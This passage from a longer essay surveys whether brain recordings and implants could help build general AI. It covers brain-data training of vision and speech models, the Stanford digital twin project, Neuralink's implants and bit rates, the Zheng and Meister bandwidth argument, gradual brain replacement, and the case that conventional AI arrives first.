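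The available recordings are also hard to combine. According to *Modular Brain AUNNs for Uploads* (Gwern, 2023), each subject usually contributes only one kind of data, so the EEG comes from one mouse and the wiring diagram from another. Some regions are missing from nearly every dataset, so data from other brains can't fill the gap. Gwern proposes training one network module per region on whatever data exist for that region, while also training all the modules together to reproduce whole-brain measurements such as EEG. A model pretrained on many brains might then need only a partial scan to imitate a particular person. Gwern describes the key step, training on the whole-brain measurements, as "furiously handwaving".

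### How the training works

Experiments so far are much more modest. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) gives one of the clearest accounts of the method, which has four steps.

1. **Record responses to stimuli.** In one of the datasets they used, eight people each viewed over 9,000 photographs during 30 to 40 fMRI sessions.

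2. **Show the network the same stimuli.** The network has already learned to recognise objects in the ordinary way, which researchers call pretraining. For each brain region, the researchers pick the layer of the network whose activity best predicts that region's responses.

3. **Fit a readout.** A readout is a formula that converts the layer's activity into a predicted brain response. Theirs is linear, so each predicted value is a weighted sum of the layer's activity plus a constant. The fitting procedure penalises large weights, so that the readout doesn't simply memorise noise.

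4. **Train the network.** The researchers freeze the readout and adjust the network itself. Since the readout can't change, the prediction error can fall only if the network's internal activity changes.

A training procedure needs a single number to reduce, called the loss. Here it is a weighted sum of two losses:

L_total = λ_img L_img + λ_neural L_neural

L_img is the task loss, calculated on ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. For each photograph it equals −ln(q), where q is the probability the network gave to the correct label. If q is 0.9, the loss is about 0.11, and if q is 0.5, it is about 0.69. L_neural is the error in predicting the brain:

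L_neural = (1/|B|) Σ_x Σ_(r,s) (1/p_(r,s)) ‖y_(r,s)(x) − ŷ_(r,s)(x)‖²

B is a batch of stimuli, |B| is the number of stimuli in it, and x is one of them. A brain region is r, and a subject is s. The recorded response is y, and ŷ is the response that the network and readout predict. The double bars with the small 2 mean the sum of the squared errors at all measuring points. Dividing by p, the number of measuring points in that region of that subject, keeps large regions from dominating.

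Suppose a region has two measuring points, with recorded responses of 1.0 and 0.4 and predictions of 0.7 and 0.8. The errors are 0.3 and 0.4 in size, their squares add up to 0.25, and dividing by two gives 0.125.

The two λ (lambda) terms weight the losses. Gokce and colleagues used 0.1 for the image loss and 100 for the neural loss. The two losses are in different units, so these weights don't make the brain data a thousand times as influential. The image loss is there to stop the network from losing its ability to recognise objects while it learns to predict brain activity.

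### Three scaling results from vision

Gokce and colleagues tested more than 600 vision models on eight datasets. Three datasets came from electrodes in macaques. The other five came from people, two using fMRI, two using EEG and one using magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields produced by the brain's electrical activity. They scored each model by its brain predictivity, which is the correlation between recorded brain responses to new images and the responses predicted from the model's internal activity. They adjusted the score for noise in the recordings, so that 1 is the best score the data allow.

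They first found that ordinary pretraining on more images made models better at predicting brain activity, but the gains levelled off on every dataset. Adding parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) helped less than adding images, and the benefit levelled off sooner. Architecture mattered mainly when training data were scarce. CORnet-S, a network whose design borrows from the visual cortex, did well after very little training, while vision transformers, which have much less built-in structure, did badly. With enough images the gap narrowed, and some transformers overtook CORnet-S.

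Training on brain data then raised the scores slightly further. Average predictivity rose from 0.529 to 0.535 for a small vision transformer, and the largest increase among the five networks tested was from 0.539 to 0.547. The gains kept growing with more recordings and showed signs of levelling off only on one noisy EEG dataset. They usually carried over to other datasets, even those made with a different recording method, so the networks were probably not just learning the peculiarities of one scanner.

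The largest gains came from fitting the readout to more recordings, with each doubling of the data adding roughly the same amount to the score. This is disappointing for anyone hoping to build better AI, because fitting a readout improves the translation between network and brain but leaves the network itself unchanged.

### Better at predicting brains, slightly worse at the task

The same experiments show that brain predictivity and ability can move in opposite directions. After brain training, the small transformer's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 78.3% to 76.9%, or 14 more mistakes per thousand images. Accuracy also fell in the other four networks, and with each of the six brain datasets Gokce and colleagues used for training. Stronger brain training could raise predictivity further on the dataset in use, but it usually reduced accuracy more. When the training was too strong, predictivity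 got worse as well.

Among conventionally trained vision models with at least 40% accuracy, better classifiers also predicted brain activity better, with a correlation of about 0.7. This suggests that making a vision model more capable tends to make it more brain-like by this measure, but increasing that likeness by training on brain data did not improve capability.

ImageNet is a narrow test. As Mineault and colleagues point out, 90 of its categories are breeds of dog. A network could become more human-like while getting worse at telling those breeds apart. Supporters of training on brain data also hope for benefits that ordinary accuracy doesn't measure, such as coping with unfamiliar images. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (Ying, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that some earlier vision experiments found that brain-trained networks were more robust and behaved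 more like people.

But they add that some of these benefits may have nothing to do with the brain. Researchers can check by shuffling the recordings, so that the response to a picture of a dog is paired with a picture of a chair. If a network trained on the shuffled data improves just as much, the improvement didn't come from the brain's response to each picture. Ying and colleagues cite 2025 work in which such controls sometimes reproduced much of the reported benefit. In a similar test by Gokce and colleagues, shuffling lowered predictivity, but that confirms only that their networks had learned something real about brains.

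### Brain-tuning speech models

The results for speech are more encouraging. *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning* (Moussa, Klakow and Toneva, 2024) describes brain-tuning, which trains speech models to predict the fMRI responses of people listening to stories. The tuned models improved on several speech tasks, most consistently on those that depend on meaning. Models tuned on shuffled fMRI recordings did not improve.

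A follow-up paper, *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (Moussa and Toneva, 2025), pooled data from three people who had each heard about 16 hours of autobiographical stories in a scanner. It used the data to tune two models, Wav2Vec2.0 and HuBERT, which had each already learned from 960 hours of audio. For every two-second scan, the model received the preceding ten seconds of audio and had to predict activity at some 30,000 points in the brain's hearing and language areas. The tuning changed only a set of added parameters equal to 0.625% of the model.

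Tuning improved the models' predictions of activity in the brain's language areas by up to 50%. The tuned models also matched the original models' best scores with about a fifth of the usual fMRI data per person, including for people whose scans weren't used in the tuning.

The effect on ability was smaller and harder to interpret. Moussa and Toneva tested the models on two tasks: identifying which of 39 speech sounds a clip contained, and sorting sentences into three types that speech researchers had designed to cover different ranges of sounds. The tuned models never did worse than the originals on either task, and they improved as the tuning data grew. Moussa and Toneva show the gains as curves without stating their size, and they call the tasks semantic although both are about sound.

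In the most telling comparison, Moussa and Toneva tuned the same speech models on the internal activity of Llama 2, a seven-billion-parameter text model, instead of on fMRI recordings. With enough recordings, brain-tuning matched but did not beat Llama-tuning on the two tasks. Brain-tuning was better only at predicting brain activity. An engineer who just wanted a better speech model could have used a free text model instead of brain scans.

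Researchers have since applied the method to far larger models. Ying and colleagues tuned nine models, with 4.7 to 104 billion parameters, on fMRI recordings of people watching the sitcom *Friends*, and all nine became better at predicting brain activity. When they tuned a model on three people and tested it on a fourth, it kept 97% of the improvement. This is good evidence for Gwern's assumption that brains are similar enough to learn from as a group. But adjusting all 20 billion parameters of the main model worked no better than adjusting about 61 million, probably because there was too little brain data to make use of the rest. The benchmark measured only how well the models predicted brain activity, so it doesn't show whether they also became more capable.

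### Functional digital twins

A functional digital twin is a model that predicts how a brain would respond to a stimulus. It is a simulation rather than an emulation, and has little in common with the Fudan team's Digital Twin Brain, which tried to simulate individual neurons.

Mineault and colleagues describe two kinds of digital twin. A *sensory* digital twin models one system, such as vision. Researchers can study it to learn what makes that system robust and try to build the same features into AI. An *embodied* digital twin models brain activity and behaviour together and controls a virtual body. The embodied kind is closer to AGI, since a good enough one would act like a person. It would also need far more varied data, because people have to do things while researchers record their brain activity.

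The largest human project was announced in November 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), Stanford researchers plan to collect about 14,000 hours of recordings from roughly 100 people over five years and train a single large model on them. That would be about 140 hours per person, almost nine times as much as each participant in the brain-tuning study provided. Private donors are funding the project, and Stanford has not disclosed the amount.

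The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes ten planned rounds of experiments, each covering a different area of mental life. In the first, participants watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, make memory judgements and describe what they experienced. Each person does these tasks in a powerful fMRI scanner, which locates activity to about a millimetre, and separately in a wearable MEG device, which tracks it millisecond by millisecond. The team will test the model on new conditions and other laboratories' data, and compare it with simpler models.

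The boldest part of the plan is the team's "super-resolution hypothesis". The team thinks a model that has to match a person's fMRI, MEG and behaviour together may be more detailed than any of those sources alone, rivalling recordings from inside the skull.

There is a little evidence for a weak form of this. Vaidya, Antonello and Huth (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Encoding Models on Slow fMRI Improves Prediction for Fast ECoG*, tuned a speech model on fMRI scans taken every two seconds. The tuned model was better than the original at predicting recordings from electrodes on the brain surface of nine surgical patients, even for changes too fast for fMRI to detect. But the error in those fast changes fell by only about 0.6%, and the researchers still needed electrode recordings to fit the readout. The benefit also grew only logarithmically with the amount of fMRI data, so each doubling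 of the data added about the same gain.

The Transmitter reports that questions remain about the project's scientific usefulness and feasibility. One difficulty is that each point in an fMRI scan averages over so many neurons that countless patterns of activity among them would produce the same signal. A model could therefore reproduce every scan perfectly and still be wrong about what the neurons are doing. More scans of the same kind wouldn't reveal the mistake, so the team would have to check the model against recordings from electrodes in patients' brains.

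Chan (2026), in *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain*, says the project aims to speed up the detection and treatment of brain disorders, and the institute's plan adds basic research as a goal. A model could be useful for both without being intelligent. Nothing in the plan is designed to produce AGI, and a model that predicts how people respond in a scanner would not necessarily be able to do their jobs.

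### What an hour of brain data adds to text

The main objection to brain imitation learning is that people have already recorded an enormous amount of their thinking in writing, and copying text costs almost nothing. To be worth using, brain data must therefore provide either information that text lacks or the same information more cheaply.

Brain recordings are unlikely to be cheaper. Mineault and colleagues compared the rate at which people convey information by speaking with the rate at which researchers have decoded it from brain recordings. The hourly figures below are calculated from those rates.

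| Source | Bits per second | Kilobytes per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary speech | 39 | 17.6 |
| Electrodes in the brain, decoding speech | 13.3 | 6.0 |
| fMRI, decoding text | 7.0 | 3.1 |
| EEG, spelling | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Functional ultrasound, decoding intended movements | 0.09 | 0.04 |

One EEG method reaches 16.9 bits a second, but only by having people look at flickering targets, which reveals little about how they think. At the fMRI rate in the table, all 14,000 hours of the Stanford project would carry about as much information as 2,500 hours of speech. Far more text and recorded speech already exists. fMRI also needs a special room, trained technicians and coolant for the magnet. Mineault and colleagues think electrodes and ultrasound have a better chance of becoming cheap enough, although ultrasound's information rate would have to rise more than a hundredfold to match that of ordinary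 behaviour, about 10 bits a second.

These rates may understate the value of brain data, because they measure how quickly a person can communicate through a decoder. A recording could also contain information useful for training that the person never meant to communicate. The value of recordings for training depends on how much useful information they contain that text does not, which nobody has measured.

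Mineault and colleagues' best argument for brain data is that a brain recording reflects the process that led to an answer as well as the answer. Text mostly records the results of thinking, and a network can learn to reproduce those results by a shortcut that fails in unfamiliar situations. Brain recordings could matter most where people can't explain what they do, as when a driver avoids an accident or someone senses that a conversation is going badly. They might also help with long-term planning and moral judgement. Mineault and colleagues suggest training a language model so that, before it writes its answer, it produces hidden "brain tokens" that match a person's brain activity during a hard problem.

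The argument is reasonable, but there is very little evidence for it so far. Mineault and colleagues cite one attempt to tune language models on fMRI recordings of people making moral decisions, which produced no benefit. The dataset was small, so this is only weak evidence against the idea. They estimate that improving on today's large models would take at least tens of hours of recording per person, and ideally hundreds.

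Data that is cheaper to collect than brain recordings has provided some of the same benefits. Written reasoning also shows the steps behind an answer, and Mineault and colleagues think that training on individual reasoning steps probably explains some of the improvement in OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that reasons at length before answering. For vision, researchers can collect data from volunteers through a website. They have asked people which images in a set of three are most alike and used the answers to train a network. Networks trained this way learned new categories from fewer examples and coped better with unfamiliar images, which is what Gwern hoped to get from brain recordings. Asking people to click on the important parts of a picture has also made networks harder to fool.

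For now, text and simple behavioural data are better value for money than brain recordings. Brain data could still be worth the cost for skills that people can't put into words, but someone would have to show that paying for an hour of scanning improves a model more than spending the same money on answers to questions, clicks or written explanations.

*Large Language Models Suggest a Path to Ems* proposes a preliminary test that uses only artificial networks. Researchers would train a student network on a blurred, noisy fraction of a teacher network's internal activity, much as a scanner records only a fraction of a brain's. They would then compare it with a student trained only on the teacher's answers, and find out how much blurring it takes before the internal data stops helping. If the data stopped helping at a level of detail far better than any brain recording provides, there would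 be little point in trying the same thing with people. A good result would be less conclusive, since two artificial networks have much more in common than a network and a brain.

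## Brain implants as a source of sensory data and as a link to AI

Most of the recordings in those experiments came from scanners outside the head. An implant sits much closer to the neurons, and enthusiasts make three claims about what it could do for AI. They often treat these claims as one, although each requires the hardware to do something different.

*Sensory mapping* would record how a brain handles sight, sound and touch, and use the recordings to teach an AI to perceive as people do. It needs only an implant that reads from the brain's sensory areas. *Merging* would link a person to an AI, which requires fast data transfer in both directions. It isn't strictly a route to AGI, because someone else has to build the AI first. *Gradual replacement* would swap a brain piece by piece for an artificial network that has learned to predict the brain's activity and write it back, which requires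 reading and writing on an enormous scale.

### What the supporters want

Elon Musk argues that people should merge with AI because they communicate too slowly to keep up with it. They take in a great deal of information through their eyes but send out very little, since they have to type or speak. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he compared a fast AI waiting for a human's words to a person talking to a tree. He hopes implants will raise human output by several orders of magnitude. *The Merge*, Vance's magazine profile of Neuralink's first patient, describes the goal as "the moment when flesh and machine, human intelligence and artificial intelligence, become one".

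Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, described a looser idea in a 2017 blog post also called *The Merge*. He thought merging was probably the best outcome people could hope for, and that it might mean electrodes in the brain or just a close friendship with a chatbot. He later co-founded Merge Labs, which announced itself in January 2026 with about $250 million, some of it from OpenAI. To avoid putting wires in brain tissue, the company plans to use molecules that interact with neurons, and ultrasound to carry signals in and out.

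Conduit is trying to link people to AI without surgery, by training models on recordings from sensors outside the head. Bashkansky (2026), who joined the company, predicts in *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* that in a couple of years people will talk to AI mainly by thinking, and that AI will become "a natural, joyful extension of you".

Supporters of gradual replacement argue that evolution may have stopped enlarging the human brain while extra neurons were still useful, because babies' large heads already make birth difficult. They would connect electrodes in the brain to an artificial network, train it to predict what the recorded neurons will do next, and feed the predictions back into the brain. The brain might learn to rely on this network as it relies on the cerebellum. More and more of the person's thinking would then run on the computer, until moving the rest was a small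 step. Supporters want this to happen before AGI arrives, so that enhanced people with their values intact can help make AI safe. The people who developed the plan call it highly speculative and say they are not neuroscientists.

Sensory mapping is the vaguest of these ideas and appears mostly in informal discussion. The nearest commercial project is a brain atlas from Precision Neuroscience, a New York company that lays thin films of electrodes on the brain's surface. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Precision's Brain Atlas* (2026), the atlas combines more than 180 hours of recordings from 70 patients. Benjamin Rapoport, the company's chief science officer, considers a whole-brain interface more fundamentally "a data milestone" than a hardware one. Teaching an AI from the human senses would require a far larger collection of this kind, with a record of what each patient was seeing or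 hearing.

### What Neuralink's implant reads

Neuralink's N1 implant is about the size of a coin and sits in the skull. A surgical robot inserts the implant's threads, which are finer than a human hair, into the cortex. The threads carry just over 1,000 electrodes in total. NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *First UK patient uses thought to control computer hours after Neuralink implant* says the robot places these electrodes within microns of their target neurons.

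For most participants, the threads go into the motor cortex, which controls voluntary movement. When the person tries to move a hand or imagines moving it, nearby neurons fire even though the signal never reaches the muscles. Software trained to match firing patterns to movements then moves a cursor. In the speech trial, the implant picks up attempts to speak. Neuralink's human data therefore record what people want to do and contain very little about how they see, hear or feel.

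Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, received his implant in January 2024. The company reported 21 participants in January 2026, and by November there were more than 30. The individual trials are small, and Veeva, which copies official registry entries, lists a planned 15 participants for PRIME, the original American trial. Veeva's *UAE-PRIME* lists 10 for the trial in the United Arab Emirates, and DecenTrialz's *VOICE* gives a target of six for the speech trial. NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial* reports seven participants in the British trial.

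In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let Neuralink start LINK, a pivotal trial, the kind companies use to seek permission to sell a device. Silverman notes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that this decision doesn't approve the implant itself, and that the company hasn't said how many people will take part or how long the trial will last.

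### How fast people can use it

Neuralink usually reports speed in bits per second, from a game in which the user clicks on target squares in a grid. The standard formula for such a task is

B = log₂(N − 1) × (C − I) / t

N is the number of squares, C and I are the numbers of correct and incorrect selections, and t is the time in seconds. On a grid of 900 squares, each selection is worth about 9.8 bits. A player who makes 70 correct selections and one mistake in a minute scores 9.8 × (70 − 1) / 60, or about 11.3 bits per second.

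Neuralink's record is 11.32 bits per second. Łysoń (2026), in *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki*, reports that three participants beat the previous record of 10.39. Łysoń warns that laboratories use different tasks and that the figures come from Neuralink's own technical post. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) gives 8 to 10 bits per second for able-bodied people using a mouse. The implant is still only about as fast as a mouse, although that is a huge improvement for someone who, like Arbaugh, used to work a computer with a stick in his mouth.

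Participants have also typed at 40 words per minute by imagining finger movements. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* reports that two people in BrainGate, an older academic programme, typed at up to 22 words per minute.

The best evidence on speech comes from outside Neuralink. A *Nature Medicine* study from the University of California, Davis followed a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he used his implant independently, day after day, for two years. Neuralink demonstrated a speech device in March 2026 and presented early data at an ALS conference in October, but *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* (Myle) notes that peer-reviewed accuracy figures were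 still missing. The Drey Dossier, a newsletter critical of the company, complained on 1 December that a promised peer-reviewed paper on the human trials had not appeared either.

Neuralink's most relevant result for AI may be its use of over 50,000 hours of recordings to pretrain networks that turn shifting neural signals into something more stable. Participants used to spend about 55 minutes a week recalibrating their decoders, and some now need about 10. In one experiment, a decoder still worked about 20 months after its last calibration. The company wants to build one shared model of the motor cortex from all participants' data, but Łysoń reports that models trained on several people's recordings have so far not worked any better in live use.

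### What Blindsight would write

Blindsight, Neuralink's planned second product, sends signals into the brain. A camera films the scene, a processor turns the picture into electrical pulses, and an implant delivers the pulses to the visual cortex. The person should then see phosphenes, spots of light that the stimulation produces. Because the signal bypasses the eyes and optic nerves, it could in principle help people whose eyes don't work at all.

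Nobody is known to have received Neuralink's Blindsight vision implant. zhangguanghua (2026), in *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon*, found no human data and no registered vision trial as of 3 December 2026. Neuralink's *Restore independence through clinical trials* lists active studies of device control and speech, but none of vision. The FDA gave Blindsight "breakthrough" status in September 2024, but that only speeds up the review.

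Musk's forecasts should be considered separately. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says Neuralink is ready to cure blindness* reports his claim that Blindsight will give sight to completely blind people, including those blind from birth. He expects the first version to look like early Atari graphics and later ones to beat natural sight. In June 2025 he predicted the first vision implants within 6 to 12 months, and AI Shift News' *Neuralink Blindsight* confirmed in October 2026 that the deadline had passed without one. On 3 December he said the first was close. In January 2026 he forecast that an implant with three times the capability would be ready late that year, according to IBTimes UK's *Musk Announces Neuralink With 3X Capability*.

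A rival device gives a better idea of what to expect. Surgeons at Rush University Medical Center in Chicago have implanted a wireless visual prosthesis in three blind people, after almost thirty years of development at the Illinois Institute of Technology. *Scientists test brain implant that could help people with total blindness see* (Laws, 2026) reports that the device's makers compare the result to looking at the world through the holes of a colander. The device can help with some visually guided tasks, but users can't recognise faces or read with it, and they still need a cane or a guide dog.

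Implants can write to the visual cortex, but the resulting picture is very crude. This matters beyond blindness because both merging and gradual replacement depend on writing to the brain far more precisely.

### How much of a brain 1,000 channels cover

Zanichelli and colleagues measure the size of a recording by multiplying the number of neurons by the sampling rate, which they cap at 200 samples per second. The cap is sensible because implants often sample each electrode many thousands of times a second. Without it, a recording of a few neurons would seem as large as a recording of many, even though the extra samples don't show what the unrecorded neurons were doing.

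Suppose that each of the N1's 1,024 electrodes records exactly one neuron. Then

- the implant collects 1,024 × 200 = 204,800 samples per second;
- a complete recording of the brain would collect 86 billion × 200 = 17.2 trillion;
- the implant's share is about 0.0000012%, or one part in 84 million.

The best optical recordings in animals collect roughly 100 times as much as the implant. If Musk's threefold upgrade meant three times as many channels, Neuralink would need 17 such upgrades in a row to cover a whole brain.

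Even one in 84 million overstates the implant's coverage, because channels don't correspond one-to-one with neurons. An electrode measures the voltage in the tissue around its tip, which is affected by any neuron close enough. One channel may pick up several neurons that software can't fully separate, or none at all, and two neighbouring channels may pick up the same one. The threads can also move. Some of Arbaugh's came loose after his operation, and by July 2024 only about 15% of his electrodes, or around 150, were active.

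ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* reports that Arbaugh then reached a personal record of 9.51 bits per second with those 150 or so electrodes. That is 84% of the company's best score today. Steering a cursor evidently requires recording very little of the brain's activity, so a record score in the clicking game is almost no indication of how much of that activity the implant captures.

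*The curse of dimensionality in motor cortex* (2026), a preprint that Neuralink lists among its research, points to the same conclusion. It reports that the estimated number of independent patterns in the region's activity keeps growing as researchers record more neurons, so a small sample of neurons may not be enough to find them all. A thousand channels could be enough to control a cursor and still miss most of what the motor cortex is doing, let alone the rest of the brain.

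More threads would help, but each one displaces some tissue. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes one way around this. Technicians would grow neurons outside the body and lay them on the surface of the cortex, where they would send branches into the brain. A camera or electrodes would record the transplanted cells' activity, and light would stimulate them. The idea is clever because living neurons make far finer connections than any wire, but a patent doesn't show that it works. Nobody would choose which connections the new cells made, either.

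### What an implant adds to a camera

The best argument for sensory mapping is that perception involves much more than receiving light or sound. A camera records every pixel with equal care, while a brain throws most of the detail away and keeps what matters to the person. If an AI could learn which details a brain keeps, it might need fewer examples and make fewer strange mistakes. (Whether a mind needs senses at all is a separate dispute, which comes later.)

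The trouble is that cameras and microphones already record what reaches the eyes and ears, and do it very cheaply. Suppose someone looks at a dog. Light from the dog forms an image, and the image causes activity in the visual cortex. Information about the dog can get lost at each step, but no later step can recover what an earlier one lost. In the notation of information theory, if W is the scene, S the image and R the brain's response to it, then

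I(W; R) ≤ I(W; S)

where I(W; R) is the amount of information that the response carries about the scene. A perfect recording of the visual cortex would therefore be no better than the image as a record of what was in front of the person.

The inequality assumes that the brain knows nothing about the scene except what the image supplies, which is not always true. For example, the person may remember that this particular dog bites, and the response may reflect that. The recording can therefore add information about the person's memory, attention and judgement. Researchers can get much of this information without surgery, from the similarity judgements and clicks described earlier.

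Implants also produce little data. If each of 1,024 channels reported either a spike or no spike 200 times a second, the implant would produce at most 204,800 bits per second, while a compressed high-definition video stream carries several million. Even if every channel worked perfectly, an implant in the visual cortex would record only a tiny sample of the brain's response to a picture, and a phone could have recorded the picture itself in full.

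Finding suitable volunteers is another problem. People receive visual implants because they are blind, so their brains aren't responding to the sights that an AI would need to learn from. *Masked Autoencoders Learn Perception-Relevant Representations from Resting State Neural Data* (Kovalev, Lozano and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this limit. The researchers recorded from an electrode array in the primary visual cortex of a blind participant, but had few trials in which they knew what the participant perceived, so they trained a network on 14.6 hours of spontaneous activity instead. The network learned something about the layout of the region, and its internal representations separated different perceptual states without labels. This result is encouraging for developers of visual prostheses but discouraging for sensory mapping, because the method is meant to work around a shortage of the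 data that sensory mapping requires.

Patients who have electrodes in their brains for other reasons, such as epilepsy surgery, can often see and hear normally. They could provide useful recordings, but doctors place the electrodes according to medical need and usually remove them soon afterwards.

The case for implants is stronger for touch than for sight or hearing, because the internet has plenty of video and sound but no comparable archive of what it feels like to turn a key or hold an egg. Still, a glove with pressure sensors would record the forces on the hand far more cheaply and safely than an implant. An implant would be worth considering only if engineers had used such gloves widely and found that the data still lacked something, and it would have to go into the part of the brain that handles touch.

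### Musk's bandwidth argument

Musk is right that people send information slowly. In a generous version of his argument, people output about 100 bits per second, while computers exchange billions. If typing and speaking are the bottleneck, an implant that bypasses them should let people send information much faster.

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, biologists at the California Institute of Technology, think the bottleneck is somewhere else. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), they estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, while the senses take in around a billion. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives about 10 bits per second. The earlier estimate of 39 bits per second for speech is higher largely because it doesn't account for most of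 that predictability. At one bit per character, someone speaking 160 words a minute produces about 13 bits per second.

Typing and talking both use muscles, so their speeds alone can't show whether the limit lies in movement or in thought. Tasks that involve hardly any movement are better evidence. People who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded first have to memorise it. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, which is 65 bits, and a champion memorises it in about 5.5 seconds, or 12 bits per second. If perceiving and remembering are as slow as typing, the limit is probably in thought itself, and a faster connection to a computer won't remove it. Zheng and Meister suggest that Musk could use a telephone instead of his implant, since they predict that he would communicate through the implant at about 10 bits per second.

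Everyday experience fits this too. A pianist uses ten fingers at once and a driver can chat while steering, so the body has plenty of spare channels. Yet hardly anyone can type one message while dictating another.

Musk's side can reasonably reply that Zheng and Meister count only what a person expresses or recalls in a task, and there may be more in the head than that. Someone picturing a friend's face seems to have a whole image in mind, but describing it in words takes minutes and loses most of it. An implant that read the image directly might convey it faster than any keyboard. But nobody knows how much detail a mental image contains, and the fastest implants so far are in the motor cortex, where there is no image to read.

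The results so far favour Zheng and Meister. Neuralink's record of 11.32 bits per second is close to their estimate, and its target for the speech trial, 140 words per minute, is equivalent to about 12 bits per second. *Think Fast*, from Neuralink's competitor Paradromics, reports over 200 bits per second. But in that test, researchers played sequences of tones to sheep and decoded from their brains which tones they had heard. This measured how much information the device can carry, which is useful to engineers, but it didn't require the sheep to choose what to communicate.

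Even optimistic visions of merging with AI tend to involve communication at ordinary human speed. In Bashkansky's imagined morning in 2027, a headband turns each ten seconds of vague thought into an instruction for an AI agent. The first instruction is to relabel a chart and add a simple description of each line. It is about 120 characters long, so it carries about 12 bits per second. The headband saves the user the effort of stopping to put the request into words. People might happily pay for that, but it would not make them think at the speed of a computer.

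It is also unclear how much extra bandwidth would help. A short request can now set an AI agent working for hours, and the person mostly has to decide what they want and judge whether they got it, which takes time however fast the connection is. An implant would be most useful to people who often know exactly what they want but are slowed down by typing. This is true of many people with paralysis, but of fewer office workers.

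Merge Labs has the additional problem that functional ultrasound is currently much slower than electrodes. At the 0.09 bits per second listed earlier, it would need to be over 1,000 times faster to reach 100 bits per second, though the technique is young and could improve quickly.

### Replacing a brain a piece at a time

Gradual replacement doesn't depend on how fast people can express themselves, since the brain and the artificial network would exchange raw activity rather than messages. Its supporters also argue that it could work with few channels. A thousand electrodes would be far too few to copy a brain from outside, but in gradual replacement the brain and the artificial network would learn at the same time, and the brain might learn to send the network what it needs through those electrodes. Supporters point out that the internal layers of very capable language models are only about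 10,000 numbers wide, so a narrow connection can carry useful information.

The amount of training data is less of an obstacle than one might expect. The 2020 language model GPT-3 was trained on about 570 gigabytes of text, or 4.6 trillion bits. If 1,024 electrodes each gave one bit ten times a second, one person would produce that much in about 14 years. At that rate, Neuralink's 50,000 hours would come to about 40% of GPT-3's total if every electrode had been working. But bits of brain activity aren't interchangeable with bits of text, and Neuralink's data come from many different motor cortices. The company's trouble combining them suggests that a helper would still need a lot of data from its own user.

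How well a network predicts a brain region's activity is also a misleading test of whether it could take over from that region. While the region is healthy, the easiest way to predict what its neurons will do next is from what they did a moment ago, so a network could predict very well without having learned what the region computes. Once the region was gone, the network would have no recent activity to use and would have to produce the right output from the region's inputs alone. To train a network for that, researchers would need to record nearly everything going into and out of the region, which no implant comes close to doing.

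Writing signals into the brain is even harder than reading them out. A pulse from an electrode excites many of the cells around it, so it can't easily reproduce a pattern in which one neuron fires and its neighbour doesn't. The coarse, dotted vision produced by today's visual prostheses shows roughly how precise stimulation is.

People can learn to use new signals, so supporters can reply that the brain will adapt to a crude one, but this learning is slow. Adults typically need about four months to learn braille. Users of a wristband that turns sound into vibration took a month to learn to tell three sounds apart, and were right only about 70% of the time. A stream of predicted brain activity would be much more complicated than either.

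The promised speed would also come late. Suppose part of a person's thinking moves to hardware that runs 100 times faster, and the rest stays in living tissue. If a fraction p of the work has moved and the steps have to happen in order, the overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − p) + p/100)

With half the brain's work moved to a computer, the person thinks about twice as fast. With 90% moved, the person thinks about nine times as fast. Getting most of the benefit would require moving nearly the whole brain to the computer, and engineers would have to solve much the same problems as in whole brain emulation while working on an awake patient.

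Linking a brain to AI could also change the person's beliefs or values without their noticing, which is a safety concern. To reduce the training data needed, engineers might pass the brain's signals through a language model already trained on data from the internet, and the person would then be thinking partly with that model. A change in values would defeat the plan's purpose, which is to produce enhanced people who still want what they wanted before.

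Researchers could test the central assumption without surgery. They would connect one artificial network to another through a limited number of connections, train the two together, and measure how many connections are needed before the first network's performance improves. If a few thousand were enough to help a network with billions of parameters, the case for trying something similar in animals would be much stronger. If the number had to grow in proportion to the size of the network, a human brain would need far more connections than any surgeon could make with wires.

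## The case that conventional AI comes first and costs less

Copying a brain, training AI on brain recordings and extending a brain with implants all require data or equipment that nobody has at the necessary scale. Conventional AI doesn't require that data or equipment, and it has improved very quickly. Opponents of the brain route argue that general AI will exist long before anyone can emulate a person, and that an emulation would cost far too much to compete with it.

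### What conventional AI could do by late 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Alpöge guided the approach until Claude got far ahead of him near the end. The result is hard to reconcile with the view that deep original reasoning requires copying something from a brain.

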